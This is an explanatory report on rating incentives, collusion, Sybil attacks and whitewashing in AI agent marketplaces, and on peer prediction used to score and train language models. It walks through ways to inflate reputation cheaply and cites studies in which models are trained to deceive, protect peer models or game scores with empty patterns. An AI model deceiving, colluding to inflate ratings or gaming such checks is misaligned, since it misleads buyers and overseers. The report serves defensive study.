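| 1 | 0 | 12.37 | 0 | 3.58 |
| 2 | 6.29 | 0 | 2.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | a tiny amount | 0.94 | 0 |

Scheme 1 prevents everyone from settling on the same lie. If all four customers give the same rating, whether "good" or "bad", each could earn a little by switching to the other. But four satisfied customers who honestly say "good" earn nothing, although that is a common outcome with a good plumber.

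Colluders can get around scheme 1 by giving different ratings from one another. If three customers always say "good" and the fourth always says "bad", the three earn $6.29 each, and none of the four can gain by switching. An honest customer earns about $1.82 on average. The fourth customer has little reason to join unless the others share the money or they all take turns saying "bad". Jurca and Faltings proved that when all raters can coordinate in this way, every payment scheme has some stable set of false ratings. The operator can only try to make those sets less profitable than honesty.

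Scheme 2 assumes that at least two of the four customers are honest. If the other two try to collude, each still earns at least $1 more on average by rating honestly, whatever its partner reports. When all four are honest, the scheme pays an average of about $1.25 per rating, compared with $1.15 for the cheapest scheme that ignores collusion, so protection against a colluding pair adds only about $0.10. But if all four collude and report "bad", they earn $1.58 each.

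In general, payments can make honesty the best choice for every colluder only if the coalition includes no more than half of the raters. A larger coalition can submit enough false ratings to cancel out the information from the honest ones. Jurca and Faltings also calculated payments for 5,000 randomly generated cases with 6 to 26 raters. Costs began to rise exponentially once the coalition exceeded about a third of the raters, so they suggest a third as the practical limit. They designed separate payments for a party that controls several accounts and cares only about the accounts' combined income, but these payments cost more for a coalition of the same size.

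These schemes depend on raters not knowing the other ratings when they submit their own. Once an agent knows what the others will say, its payment for each possible rating is fixed, so its own opinion of the work no longer affects which rating pays best. Agents that discuss their scores on a shared message board before submitting would defeat any such scheme.

As with ordinary peer prediction, payments can outweigh what an agent gains by marking down a rival or returning a favour, but a larger gain requires a larger payment. If the gain is computing time worth $50, scheme 2 would have to pay about $63 per honest rating. An impartial rule would remove the incentive to mark down rivals without that expense, so payments would only be needed to offset the gain from returning favours.

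It is much less clear what payment would stop an agent from protecting another. The models in Potter and colleagues' experiments weren't paid to inflate scores, and the results don't show how much money would have changed their behaviour. Collusion-resistant payments also rely on most raters being honest. That condition could fail if most raters run on a model that tends to protect its peers, because they could all inflate the same score without agreeing to.

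## Whether a reputation can be tied to one agent and to real work

Jurca and Faltings could make honesty the best choice for raters only when at most half of them colluded. Where anyone can open an account for a few cents, one party can control most of the raters without colluding with anyone. A buyer who sees a good reputation score then can't tell how many parties contributed to it, or whether any of them used the service.

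Sybil attacks are one way to exploit accounts that are easy to create. Another is *whitewashing*, in which a user with a poor reputation starts again under a new name (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2011). An agent that sells code reviews could do both: praise itself from fake accounts, cheat its customers, and drop the name once complaints arrive. On Moltbook, the average owner had nearly 90 accounts.

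An agent can also earn a good record honestly and then use it to get a job where cheating is profitable. Suppose it makes $2 per job and has a 5% chance after each job of getting no more work. Its expected profit from this job and all later ones is $2 / 0.05 = $40, so it gains by cheating on any job where it could steal more than $40, even if nobody ever hires it again. A hundred good ratings for small jobs are therefore weak evidence of how it will behave on a $500 one. If it can return under a new name, it loses less by cheating, and smaller thefts become profitable too.

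### What free names cost

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modeled how whitewashing affects a community. Players meet in random pairs, and each cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two defectors get nothing. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and its partner loses 1. After every round, a fixed share of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what each name has done.

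If nobody can change names, a simple rule keeps everyone cooperating. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule in the last round, and defect against anyone who broke it. A player that cheats gains 1 point now but loses 2 in the next round, when its partner punishes it. Cheating gains nothing on average as long as the player has at least an even chance of still being in the game for that round.

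This rule fails when new names are free. A player can defect, take a new name and defect again, earning 2 points a round while honest players earn 1.

The community can respond by making newcomers "pay their dues". Veterans defect against newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway. A newcomer then loses 1 point in its first round instead of gaining 1, so a player who changes names loses as much as it would have under the old punishment. But honest newcomers lose those points too. If a tenth of the players are new in each round, about 18% of pairs consist of a newcomer and a veteran, and each of those pairs earns 1 point in total instead of 2. The population therefore earns about 9% less than it would under full cooperation.

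In theory, players could avoid this loss by agreeing to stop cooperating forever as soon as anyone defects. The threat would deter defection, but one malicious player or one mistake would end cooperation for everyone. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with a small, persistent chance of malice or mistakes, no equilibrium achieves substantially more cooperation than the one with dues.

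They also considered changing the rules on names. An entry fee lets a community trust newcomers, but it shuts out people who would gain less than the fee. Another option is a certificate that gives each person one name per community for life, without revealing who they are. Operators can copy their agents at will, so certifying each agent would achieve little. The certificate would have to go to the operator, which is close to Törnberg's proposal to hold the person or organisation behind an agent accountable.

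None of these measures stops players from defecting just before they leave. Players in the model don't know when they will leave, but Friedman and Resnick note that those who can choose when to leave may defect at the end. They cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis in which owners stay honest to the end because they can sell their name, and a damaged name is worth less, but a buyer may want a good name only to abuse it.

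### Why the pattern of ratings is not enough

Fake accounts mostly rate one another, but Cheng and Friedman (2005) showed in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that an operator can't detect them from the ratings alone if the scoring rule treats all accounts alike. Traupman describes such a rule as one whose scores stay the same when someone relabels the accounts.

An attacker can fake a good reputation by copying the whole network. Suppose A, B and C have excellent ratings from one another and D has poor ones. D opens four accounts and has them rate each other exactly as A, B, C and D did. The two halves of the network are now identical apart from the names. Any scoring rule that ignores names must give the copy of A the same score as the real A, so D now controls an account with a reputation as good as A's.

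A scoring rule therefore has to start from somewhere in particular, such as the buyer's own experience or a few accounts that the operator already trusts. EigenTrust does the latter. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it for file-sharing networks, where malicious users answered searches with fake or damaged files. It gives more weight to ratings from accounts that themselves have good reputations:

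1. Each account i counts its satisfactory dealings with each account j and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones. The result is s(i, j).
2. It replaces negative results with zero and divides by its total, so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1:
   c(i, j) = max(s(i, j), 0) / Σₖ max(s(i, k), 0).
   An account that trusts nobody gives all its trust to the pre-trusted accounts.
3. The pre-trusted accounts start with equal shares of the total reputation, and all others start with none. These starting shares are p(j).
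4. In each round, every account passes on its reputation in proportion to the trust it gives, except for a fraction a, which goes back to the pre-trusted accounts:
   new t(j) = (1 − a) Σᵢ c(i, j) t(i) + a p(j).
5. The rounds continue until the scores t settle. In a simulated network of 1,000 accounts, this took fewer than ten rounds.

Dividing by the total stops an attacker from gaining influence by handing out enormous scores. Because negative results become zero, a bad record is no worse than an empty one, so an account gains nothing by whitewashing. But the scores also can't distinguish a known cheat from a stranger.

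A small network shows what the pre-trusted accounts do. A, B and C are honest. A divides its trust equally between B and C, and B trusts only A. C has had one good deal with A and one with X, so it divides its trust between them. X belongs to an attacker and at first rates nobody, so its reputation goes back to A. The attacker then opens a second account, Y, and X and Y rate only each other. The table shows the final scores.

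| Account | No pre-trusted account | A pre-trusted, a = 0.2, before Y exists | A pre-trusted, a = 0.2, with Y | A pre-trusted, a = 0.5, with Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 51% | 38% | 62% |
| B | 0% | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| C | 0% | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| X | 100% together with Y | 8% | 17% | 5% |
| Y | see X | – | 14% | 3% |

Without a pre-trusted account, C passes half its reputation to X in every round and none of it returns, so X and Y eventually hold all the reputation. When A is pre-trusted, part of everyone's reputation returns to A in each round, and X and Y together get only 31%.

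The attacker still gains from opening Y. X's score rises from 8% to 17%, which is more than B or C has, and Y gets 14% without having done any work. Opening more accounts would add nothing, because the only reputation entering the group comes from C. Raising a to 0.5 reduces the pair's share to 8%, but A then has 62% of the reputation, and scores depend more on how close an account is to A. If the operator had pre-trusted X by mistake, X and Y would again have all the reputation.

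In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, EigenTrust greatly reduced bad downloads even when 70% of the accounts belonged to one malicious group. But it doesn't fully resist Sybil attacks, since in the example X doubled its score by opening Y. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues found that EigenTrust withstood three kinds of coalition attack but did poorly against one that combined two types of malicious account. X and Y could work together similarly, with X serving customers honestly and Y using the borrowed reputation to cheat.

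Rules based on *maximum flow* offer a stronger guarantee. They treat each trust link as a pipe with limited capacity, and an account's reputation is the most that can flow to it from whoever is asking. If C's one good deal gives its link to X a capacity of 1, A can't score X or Y above 1, however highly they rate each other. Extra accounts can't raise this limit because all flow from A to the attacker's accounts must pass through that link. But the attacker could open 10,000 accounts that each score 1, and cheat a different customer with each.

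### Feedback on three blockchains

ERC-8004's public registries are a large field test of reputation with cheap accounts. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all the feedback on Ethereum and two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, from the registries' launch in early 2026 to 13 May. By then the registries held 173,473 agents and about 155,000 pieces of feedback. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that declared a service, so most were placeholders.

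A feedback record contains the agent's number, the reviewer's address, a score, and up to two free-form tags that name what the score measures. It can also link to a file with more detail, such as proof that the reviewer paid for the service. A reviewer can revoke a record, but it remains visible. A buyer chooses which reviewers and tags to include, and a function returns the average score. The registry doesn't keep an official reputation score.

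The registry's only rule against self-promotion is that an agent's owner or authorised operator can't rate it. The rule applies only to their addresses, so an owner can get around it by putting a little money into a new wallet and rating the agent from it.

Xiong and colleagues set out four conditions that a trustworthy score must meet, and found that the registry met none of them:

- *The scores must measure the same thing on the same scale.* Some reviewers on Base entered revenue in dollars where others gave marks out of 100. Choosing a single tag doesn't solve this. Ethereum's "review" tag has a median score of 4, but the middle half of its scores runs from 4 to 86, apparently because some reviewers rate out of 5 and others out of 100.
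- *A few raters must not be able to move the score at will.* The registry accepts numbers as large as 10³⁸ in either direction. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero.
- *Feedback must reflect a real transaction.* About 99% of records on Ethereum and Base, and all of those on BSC, had neither a payment proof nor a link to a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had made no payment of the kind used by x402, a common protocol for agents to pay for web services.
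- *Manipulation must cost more than it can earn.* The median cost of posting a record was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base.

Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 would rule out the most extreme attack. An attacker who wanted to raise an average of m over n ratings to a target τ would then need n(τ − m) / (100 − τ) perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 would need ten perfect ratings to reach 90, which would cost less than three cents on Base. Most agents have so few ratings that they would need even fewer perfect ones. Where ratings appeared to be out of 100, the median agent on each chain needed one perfect rating to reach 90.

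The researchers compared these costs with the payments that agents received. Agents on Base with payments traceable to them received a median total of $0.70, or 259 times the cost of one record. An attacker wouldn't gain the whole amount, but even 0.4% of it would cover the cost of one record. The study didn't test whether manipulated scores led to any losses.

### Who wrote the reviews

To find Sybil reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to the wallet that first funded it, then to that wallet's first funder, and so on back to the original source. They flagged reviewers that shared a source, even across different blockchains, and recalculated every agent's score without those reviewers' feedback.

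| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Flagged reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A shared source of money doesn't prove shared control. Thousands of unrelated customers may withdraw their first funds from the same wallet at a cryptocurrency exchange, and a platform may fund its new users' wallets. The researchers excluded smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) when they identified funding sources, but they mention no similar exclusion for exchanges. The flagged shares could therefore be too high.

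The method also misses some Sybil reviewers. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets then became inactive. The researchers found this group only by separately tracing the contract's payments back to the operator. A careful attacker could fund each wallet from a different source.

The flagged reviewers' behavior is further evidence that many of them were not independent. On BSC, 20 reviewers who shared a funder wrote 21,863 records, about three quarters of the chain's feedback, and gave a score of 70 in 73% of them. They posted 6,295 records in their busiest 24 hours. Unrelated customers of the same exchange would be unlikely to do this.

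It is less clear that the reviewers wanted to promote the agents. Among agents that still had some feedback after the flagged reviews were removed, those reviews had raised the median Ethereum agent's score by 11 points but lowered the median BSC agent's by 9. On Base, 98.5% of rated agents without even a link to a registration file had flagged feedback, and promoting a placeholder has little point. Some of the feedback may come from automated services that score everything in the registry. Either way, a buyer who counts each wallet as a separate opinion is misled.

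### Repairing the registry

Xiong and colleagues report that ERC-8004's designers intended the registry only to make feedback public, with outside services choosing reliable reviewers and calculating scores. The designers never meant the plain average to serve as a reputation score. Buyers must name the reviewers they want to include, and according to the standard, averages over all reviewers are open to Sybil attacks.

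This division of labour fits Cheng and Friedman's result, since each service can start from reviewers it already trusts. But the systems for rating reviewers that the designers expected did not yet exist when the study ended. A service called Helixa calculates its own scores for agents on Base, but these only help buyers who use it. Outside services also can't recover information that nobody recorded. If a service on Base removed all flagged feedback, most rated agents would have no score, although that is better than a false one.

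Xiong and colleagues recommend changes to the registry. Each tag should have a fixed unit and range, and the default score should be a median or another average that limits the effect of extreme values. The registry should also limit how much any one reviewer, or any group of wallets with the same funder, can affect a score. Influencing a score should cost more as the amount at stake grows. For example, reviewers could put down a deposit that they lose if a dispute goes against them. Xiong and colleagues did not build or test these changes.

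A median would help little by itself, because an attacker can control it by posting more ratings than everyone else combined. Rated agents on Base have about four ratings on average, so for an average agent, five false ratings would be enough and would cost a little over one cent. Even for the agent with 1,552 ratings, an attacker would need 1,553, which would cost about $4.20 at Base's prices. The limit on each funder matters more, but it encourages attackers to hide their funding.

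The researchers would also require evidence of a real transaction, such as a payment. Some reviewers already link to proof of payment, but the registry doesn't check it. On Base, 92.6% of the records with a payment proof came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among records without any evidence, so the researchers conclude that claiming to have proof doesn't indicate that feedback is genuine.

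In their data from Base, 669 records gave a code identifying a specific payment, and 668 of those codes led to a real transfer into the same escrow service, which holds a client's money until the work is done. Some of the flagged reviewers may therefore be genuine customers who happened to share a funder. Alternatively, the attackers may have paid their own agents, which costs little because the money comes back to them. If fees were 5%, making $100 of real payments would cost them $5.

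Checking the proofs of payment would stop reviewers from inventing payments, but not from paying themselves. It could also reject honest feedback. Xiong and colleagues propose that the registry confirm that the reviewer paid the agent's registered wallet before posting feedback. But the escrow service pays agents at other addresses, none of which matched a registered wallet, so the proposed check would reject nearly all the existing proofs on Base.

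### Capping what an attacker can steal

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), presented in October, limits how much money buyers can lose and does not try to identify false reviews. It gives each trust link a capacity in money. A buyer can pay a seller only if one or more chains of links from the buyer to the seller have enough unused capacity for the whole payment. The money goes directly to the seller, and the system reserves the same amount of capacity on those links.

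The buyer's feedback then determines what happens to the reserved capacity:

- Positive feedback releases it and adds the amount of the payment to the buyer's direct link to the seller.
- Neutral feedback only releases it. The same happens if the buyer gives no feedback before a deadline.
- Negative feedback removes it permanently.

Suppose only two links, each with a capacity of $10, connect honest agents to an attacker's group of accounts. Every payment from an honest buyer to the group has to use at least one of these links, so honest buyers never have more than $20 at risk at once. If the group steals $10 through each link and the victims complain, both links drop to zero and no further payments can get through. The limit would still be $20 if the attacker opened 10,000 accounts and gave each a $1,000 link to the others. Calculating a separate maximum-flow score for each account wouldn't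 enforce this limit, because all the accounts share the capacity of the same two links.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, in general, honest agents' exposure at any moment is at most the total capacity of the links from honest agents to malicious ones. When they tested this with up to 10,000 fake accounts, exposure stayed at the limit, but it grew in proportion to the number of accounts under two rules that simply added up positive feedback.

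The cap also limits how much the group can steal when it finally cheats. Every satisfied customer raises the cap, so if honest buyers pay the group another $30 for good work, honest buyers could then lose up to $50 at once. An attacker who wants to steal thousands of dollars at once must first do roughly that much honest business or buy the trust.

New sellers can buy their first trust from *TrustRoots*, accounts the system assumes are honest, much like EigenTrust's pre-trusted accounts. A link with a capacity of $10 costs a non-refundable $10. This is an entry fee in Friedman and Resnick's sense, but its size matches the damage a newcomer could do. Splitting the money among a thousand accounts doesn't buy more capacity.

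Malicious buyers can also attack the system by complaining about good work, which destroys capacity between honest agents. If chains are limited to six links, the proof shows that this damage is at most five times what the attackers have paid honest sellers. The attackers may get some of those payments back as refunds, so the attack may cost them less than they paid. A malicious buyer can also reserve capacity, let the deadline pass and reserve it again, which keeps honest buyers from using it.

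The protection makes trade harder. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network of 1,055 accounts and 1,628 links from Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments on it. The network lacked the capacity for 44 of them, and only 50 went through even with the loosest limits on the length and number of chains. Almost all payments succeeded in larger, denser simulated networks. Until a market's network is that large and dense, honest agents with few links will struggle to sell anything, much like newcomers who must first prove themselves.

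The cap also depends on honest agents being careful about whom they trust. Li, Mittal and colleagues object to Sybil defences based on social networks partly because attackers can trick people into trusting them. An attacker who persuades one honest agent to extend $1,000 of trust raises the cap by $1,000.

The cap also limits only how much an attacker can steal at one time, not total losses. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the deadline, the system releases the capacity and the attacker can steal another $20. Someone who buys a faulty proof or a subtly wrong analysis may even leave positive feedback, which raises the limit for the next theft.

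## Whether peer prediction works on language models

Proof of payment shows that a buyer used a service, but not that the buyer could tell good work from bad. Peer prediction is meant to pay raters for careful ratings, but its guarantees assume that raters want the payment. A language model has no obvious use for a payment, so researchers mostly treat it as a score for ranking or training models.

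*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) ranks models by how much information their answers share with a peer's on the same tasks, such as reviewing papers. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) go further and train a model on the score.

### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

In Qiu, Carroll and Allen's method, several *participants* answer the same question, and one or more *experts*, which can be much smaller models, help to score the answers. A participant is the *source* when the method is scoring its answer, and the *target* when the expert has to predict its answer. The method has five steps:

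1. Each participant answers the question without seeing the other answers.
2. An expert reads the question, and the method records the probability it gives to the target's exact answer.
3. The expert reads the question again together with the source's answer, and the method records the new probability.
4. The source's score is
   log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).
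5. The method repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert, and averages each participant's scores as source.

The expert is a language model, so it can assign a probability to any piece of text. The researchers feed it the target's answer and add up the log probabilities, without asking it which answer is better. Their prompt presents the source and target as two students, Alice and Bob, and shows how each answered three earlier questions.

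In the earlier example, half the programs are good and each rater is right 80% of the time. Without the source's rating, an ideal expert gives the target a 50% chance of saying "good". If the source says "good", that rises to 68%. The source then scores ln(0.68/0.50) = 0.31 if the target agrees and ln(0.32/0.50) = −0.45 if it doesn't. Honest raters average 0.07. A rater that reverses its ratings averages −0.21 if the rest are honest. If everyone always says "good", the expert can already predict the target's rating without the source's, so every source scores zero. The honest average is the mutual information between two raters' reports, which Kong and Schoenebeck had proposed as a payment.

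### What the theorems guarantee

Qiu, Carroll and Allen's first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a *prior*, meaning that before anyone answers, they agree on how likely each combination of answers is. In the example, they would all put the chance that two given raters both say "good" at 34%. Under this assumption, there is an equilibrium in which participants answer honestly and experts report their true probabilities, and no other equilibrium gives a participant a higher expected score. The proof uses the fact that a participant can't make its answer more informative by altering it.

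According to the theorem, the honest equilibrium is also best for experts, but the proof covers only participants. Experts earn log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) + log Pr(target's answer). In the example, that averages −1.32 when everyone is honest and zero when everyone always says "good". Experts would therefore earn more if participants were uninformative, which could matter if someone trained both groups together.

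Models with different training data are unlikely to share a prior. The second theorem allows priors to differ, as long as each is drawn independently from the same population and the differences are bounded. With enough participants and experts, honesty is approximately an equilibrium, meaning a participant can gain only a small amount, ε, by lying. This is because a lie that exploits one expert's odd beliefs is unlikely to work on the average of many experts.

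The theorem requires the number of participants and the number of experts each to be at least

[16(I₀ + L₀) / ε] × ln[(I₀ + L₀) / ε + |A| / δ].

Here I₀ limits how much one answer can reveal about another, L₀ limits how far priors can differ, |A| is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Qiu and Carroll give the example of a question with four options, where everyone thinks each option has at least a 1% chance. I₀ and L₀ could then each be as high as ln 97, or about 4.6. Limiting the gain from lying to 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about 7,500 participants and as many experts, and free-text answers would take far more.

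The main training experiment had four participants and one expert. The theorem doesn't show that the method works with groups this small. It may still work, because bounds like the theorem's are often much too cautious, but the evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

### Telling honest models from deceptive ones

The experiments used models with 135 million to 405 billion *parameters*, the numbers that a model learns in training. The 37,079 questions came from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law. Qiu and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions to require free-form answers and used the answer key only to check their results.

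For the training test, the researchers corrupted Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers, then tried to repair it with peer prediction. Four copies of the original model answered the questions, one of them told to deceive, and an expert model with only 0.135 billion parameters provided the scores. The researchers paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and used 120,000 of these pairs to train the corrupted model to prefer the high-scoring answers.

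This recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost. Training on scores out of ten from a judge model recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. But three of the four participants were honest, which favoured peer prediction.

Another test measured how well the scores separated honest participants from deceptive copies of the same model. Judges did worse than guessing when the participants were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a misleading source harms a weak expert's prediction more, because a weak expert depends on the source while a strong one can work out much of the target's answer alone. They found a similar trend with a model that had learned, through ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people.

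The detailed results are more mixed. The researchers compared one honest copy with one deceptive copy in 36 combinations of expert and participant models. The honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions (chance would give 50%). The highest figure came from an expert nearly five times larger than the participants, although two small experts did almost as well with larger participants.

The theorem also doesn't explain why the honest copy usually won. If A's answer makes B's twice as likely, then by Bayes' rule B's answer makes A's twice as likely. An expert with perfectly consistent probabilities would therefore give two participants the same score for predicting each other. Whether this test succeeds depends on how real language models predict text, so an operator would need to repeat the test with any new expert.

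An honest answer can also be wrong. The table shows how strongly the scores correlated with whether answers were correct. The participants had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
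| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that such correlations tend to be low because an answer is either right or wrong while the score varies continuously, but that doesn't explain the negative correlations. With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones, and the largest judge did better than any peer-prediction expert. Peer prediction therefore looks most useful when the participants are much stronger than any judge the operator trusts.

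Results also varied by subject. With scores averaged within each domain, the correlation with accuracy was 0.50 overall and 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method worked best in mathematics, which is one of the subjects where operators can most easily check answers directly and so least need peer prediction.

### Paying judges for one another's verdicts

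Qiu and colleagues scored answers to questions, while Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to peer rating in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*. A *generator* is told to answer a question either correctly or incorrectly, and three *discriminators* each judge whether the answer is correct. The generator earns a reward when the majority verdict matches its instruction. Each discriminator's reward depends on the other discriminators' verdicts.

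The payment compares two discriminators over a batch of answers, which the system splits into two parts. In each part, let a be the number of answers that both call correct, d the number that both call incorrect, and b and c the numbers for the two kinds of disagreement. The system calculates the determinant

ad − bc

for each part and multiplies the two results. A discriminator's payment is the total of these products over all the other discriminators.

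Suppose a batch has eight answers, split into two parts of four, and two discriminators agree on all of them. If they call two answers in each part correct and two incorrect, both determinants are 2 × 2 − 0 = 4, and the payment, which is their product, is 16. If they call everything correct, both determinants are zero and so is the payment. But if one discriminator reverses all its verdicts in the first case, both determinants become −4 and their product is still 16, so a discriminator that swaps the labels is paid as much as an honest one.

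When a batch has at least four answers, a discriminator gets its highest expected payment by reporting honestly, whatever the others do. This guarantee requires that the tasks are similar, that each discriminator follows the same strategy on all of them, and that mistakes are independent. As with Kong and Schoenebeck's payments, an honest discriminator still earns nothing if the others call every answer correct.

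Chen, Zhu and colleagues also proved that discriminators can learn from the payments. After each round, a discriminator becomes more likely to give verdicts that would increase its payment. Its *regret*, the total amount by which it falls short of the best fixed strategy, grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. The limit on its average shortfall per round therefore shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows. In theory, the discriminators eventually settle on honest reporting.

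However, the proof assumes that the discriminators start near honest reporting and stay there. It therefore shows that nearly honest discriminators can become honest, but not that the payments would make dishonest ones honest. The experiments ran for only ten rounds, too few to test long-run behavior.

The table shows accuracy on four multiple-choice exams. ARC consists of school science questions. The comparison methods include ranking answers by their probability and rewarding a discriminator for agreeing with the generator.

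| Exam | Best comparison method, majority vote | Best single discriminator before the game | Majority vote after the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.6% | 90.4% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.0% | 82.9% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 18.1% | 17.4% | 22.5% |

The gain on MMLU is nearly 11 points over the best comparison method but only 8 over the best single discriminator. The GPQA result is still below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

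Honesty may not have caused the gains. On MMLU, the discriminators' accuracies rose from 63%, 42% and 46% to 68%, 69% and 69%. Rewarding a model for honest reports can't give it information it lacks. The weaker discriminators may have had information that their first verdicts didn't reflect, or they may have moved towards verdicts that the others shared. Chen and colleagues describe the process as cross-agent learning. If the discriminators did learn from each other, their final verdicts are no longer independent, although the guarantee assumes independent mistakes. Rewarding the same discriminators only for agreeing would show how much the determinant adds.

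*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found gains among cooperating models. Three small models answered each mathematics question in turn, seeing the earlier answers. A score like Qiu and colleagues' measured how well each answer predicted the final answer, and the researchers used it to adjust how strongly each model trained on its own answer. Average accuracy on three tests rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points, more than from training on majority answers, and the gains levelled off with repetition.

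The models had no incentive to lie. They trained on questions from the same tests, though without the answers, so the gains may not carry over to new questions. The formula also gave more weight to answers that were worse at predicting the last one, which makes it hard to tell why the score helped.

### Copies, majorities and shared mistakes

Qiu and colleagues' formula also rewards shared mistakes. In the example with programs, two copies that always make the same mistakes average ln(1/0.5) = 0.69, about ten times as much as independent raters. Raters that agree to judge by the program's length get the same average. The theorem doesn't rule out such an agreement, because it assumes that a participant can only report or alter its own opinion of the work.

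Using different models helps only partly, since Hossain and colleagues found that they share many mistakes too. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, two of the three discriminators were Qwen models, and one was also the generator, so it was judging its own answers. That makes it hard to assume that mistakes were independent.

Qiu and colleagues checked whether their score only rewarded answers that resembled the majority's. They mixed participants from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, with as many deceptive models as honest ones, and weaker experts still did better. But in a group of four Llama models with a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive participants scored higher than the honest ones once they made up half the group. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, the honest ones still scored higher when half the group was deceptive, and the results were mixed when three of the four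 were. The deceptive models had received the same instruction to deceive but hadn't coordinated their answers, so deliberate collusion could be harder to resist.

Even a group with no deceptive members can agree on a wrong answer. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight candidate answers to each of many medical questions. On three exams, between 13% and 22% of unanimous answers were wrong, and on a harder exam 79% were. Telling the model to play devil's advocate overturned none of the 746 unanimous answers tested. Giving the model retrieved evidence against the answer overturned 14% to 27% of the wrong answers and 3% to 6% of the right ones. A score based only on how well answers predict one another cannot take such evidence into account.

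More opinions don't reliably solve this either. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) polled models on five benchmarks and found no consistent improvement over a single answer, even at 25 times the cost. Agreement works better where different models make different mistakes. On a set of competition mathematics problems, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that choosing among twelve candidate answers by agreement across models was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for choosing the most common candidate. Neither study tested peer prediction, but peer prediction scores depend on the same patterns of agreement.

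Dishonest experts can also undermine the method. Qiu and colleagues assumed that experts were honest and didn't use the rewards for experts in any experiment. Reading probabilities directly from a small model probably leaves it less room to lie than asking for its verdict would. But Potter and colleagues observed that models tend to protect other models, so an operator shouldn't assume that more capable experts will be honest.

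### Whether models could learn to beat the score

*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) tested a related score against deliberate tampering. A critic model receives two texts, such as two summaries, and labels them as describing the same source or different sources. The score is the share of same-source pairs it labels correctly plus the share of different-source pairs it labels correctly, minus 1, so a critic that guesses scores zero on average.

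The researchers gave each of ten tasks to about 30 agents, some faithful and others careless or manipulative. They measured how often a pair of faithful texts scored higher than a pair with one faithful and one problematic text. The faithful pair scored higher 70% to 77% of the time for translations and summaries, but only 54% of the time for peer reviews of machine-learning papers (guessing would give 50%). Averaged over groups of agents, the score put good-faith reviews well ahead of the others, while a judge asked to pick the better review tended to prefer the problematic ones. The score may therefore be more useful for comparing reviewers over time than for judging a single review.

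Robertson and Koyejo then altered summaries of Reddit posts by changing the case of letters, adding tags, inserting repeated patterns or padding the text with the letter X. These changes added nothing useful, yet all four raised the score, by 0.03 to 0.11. Faithful pairs won 71% to 76% of the time, down from 77%. A judge with access to the source did worse on the altered texts, at 54% to 67%. The score was therefore more reliable than the judge on altered texts, but agents could still raise it by adding the same empty pattern. The mathematical guarantee applies when one agent alters its own report, but not when several agents add the same thing.

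Robertson and Koyejo fixed these alterations in advance. They didn't test an agent that learns to overlap with others as much as possible, for example by filling its summary with source details whether or not they are useful.

None of these studies gave the rated models a real chance to learn to coordinate against the score. Qiu and colleagues calculated their scores before training began, so the model got no feedback on its new answers. Chen and colleagues' discriminators responded to one another, but only for ten rounds, and nobody tested whether they would find a shared shortcut. Feng and Zhang's models were cooperating. As of December 2026, no independent team appears to have replicated Qiu and colleagues' results.

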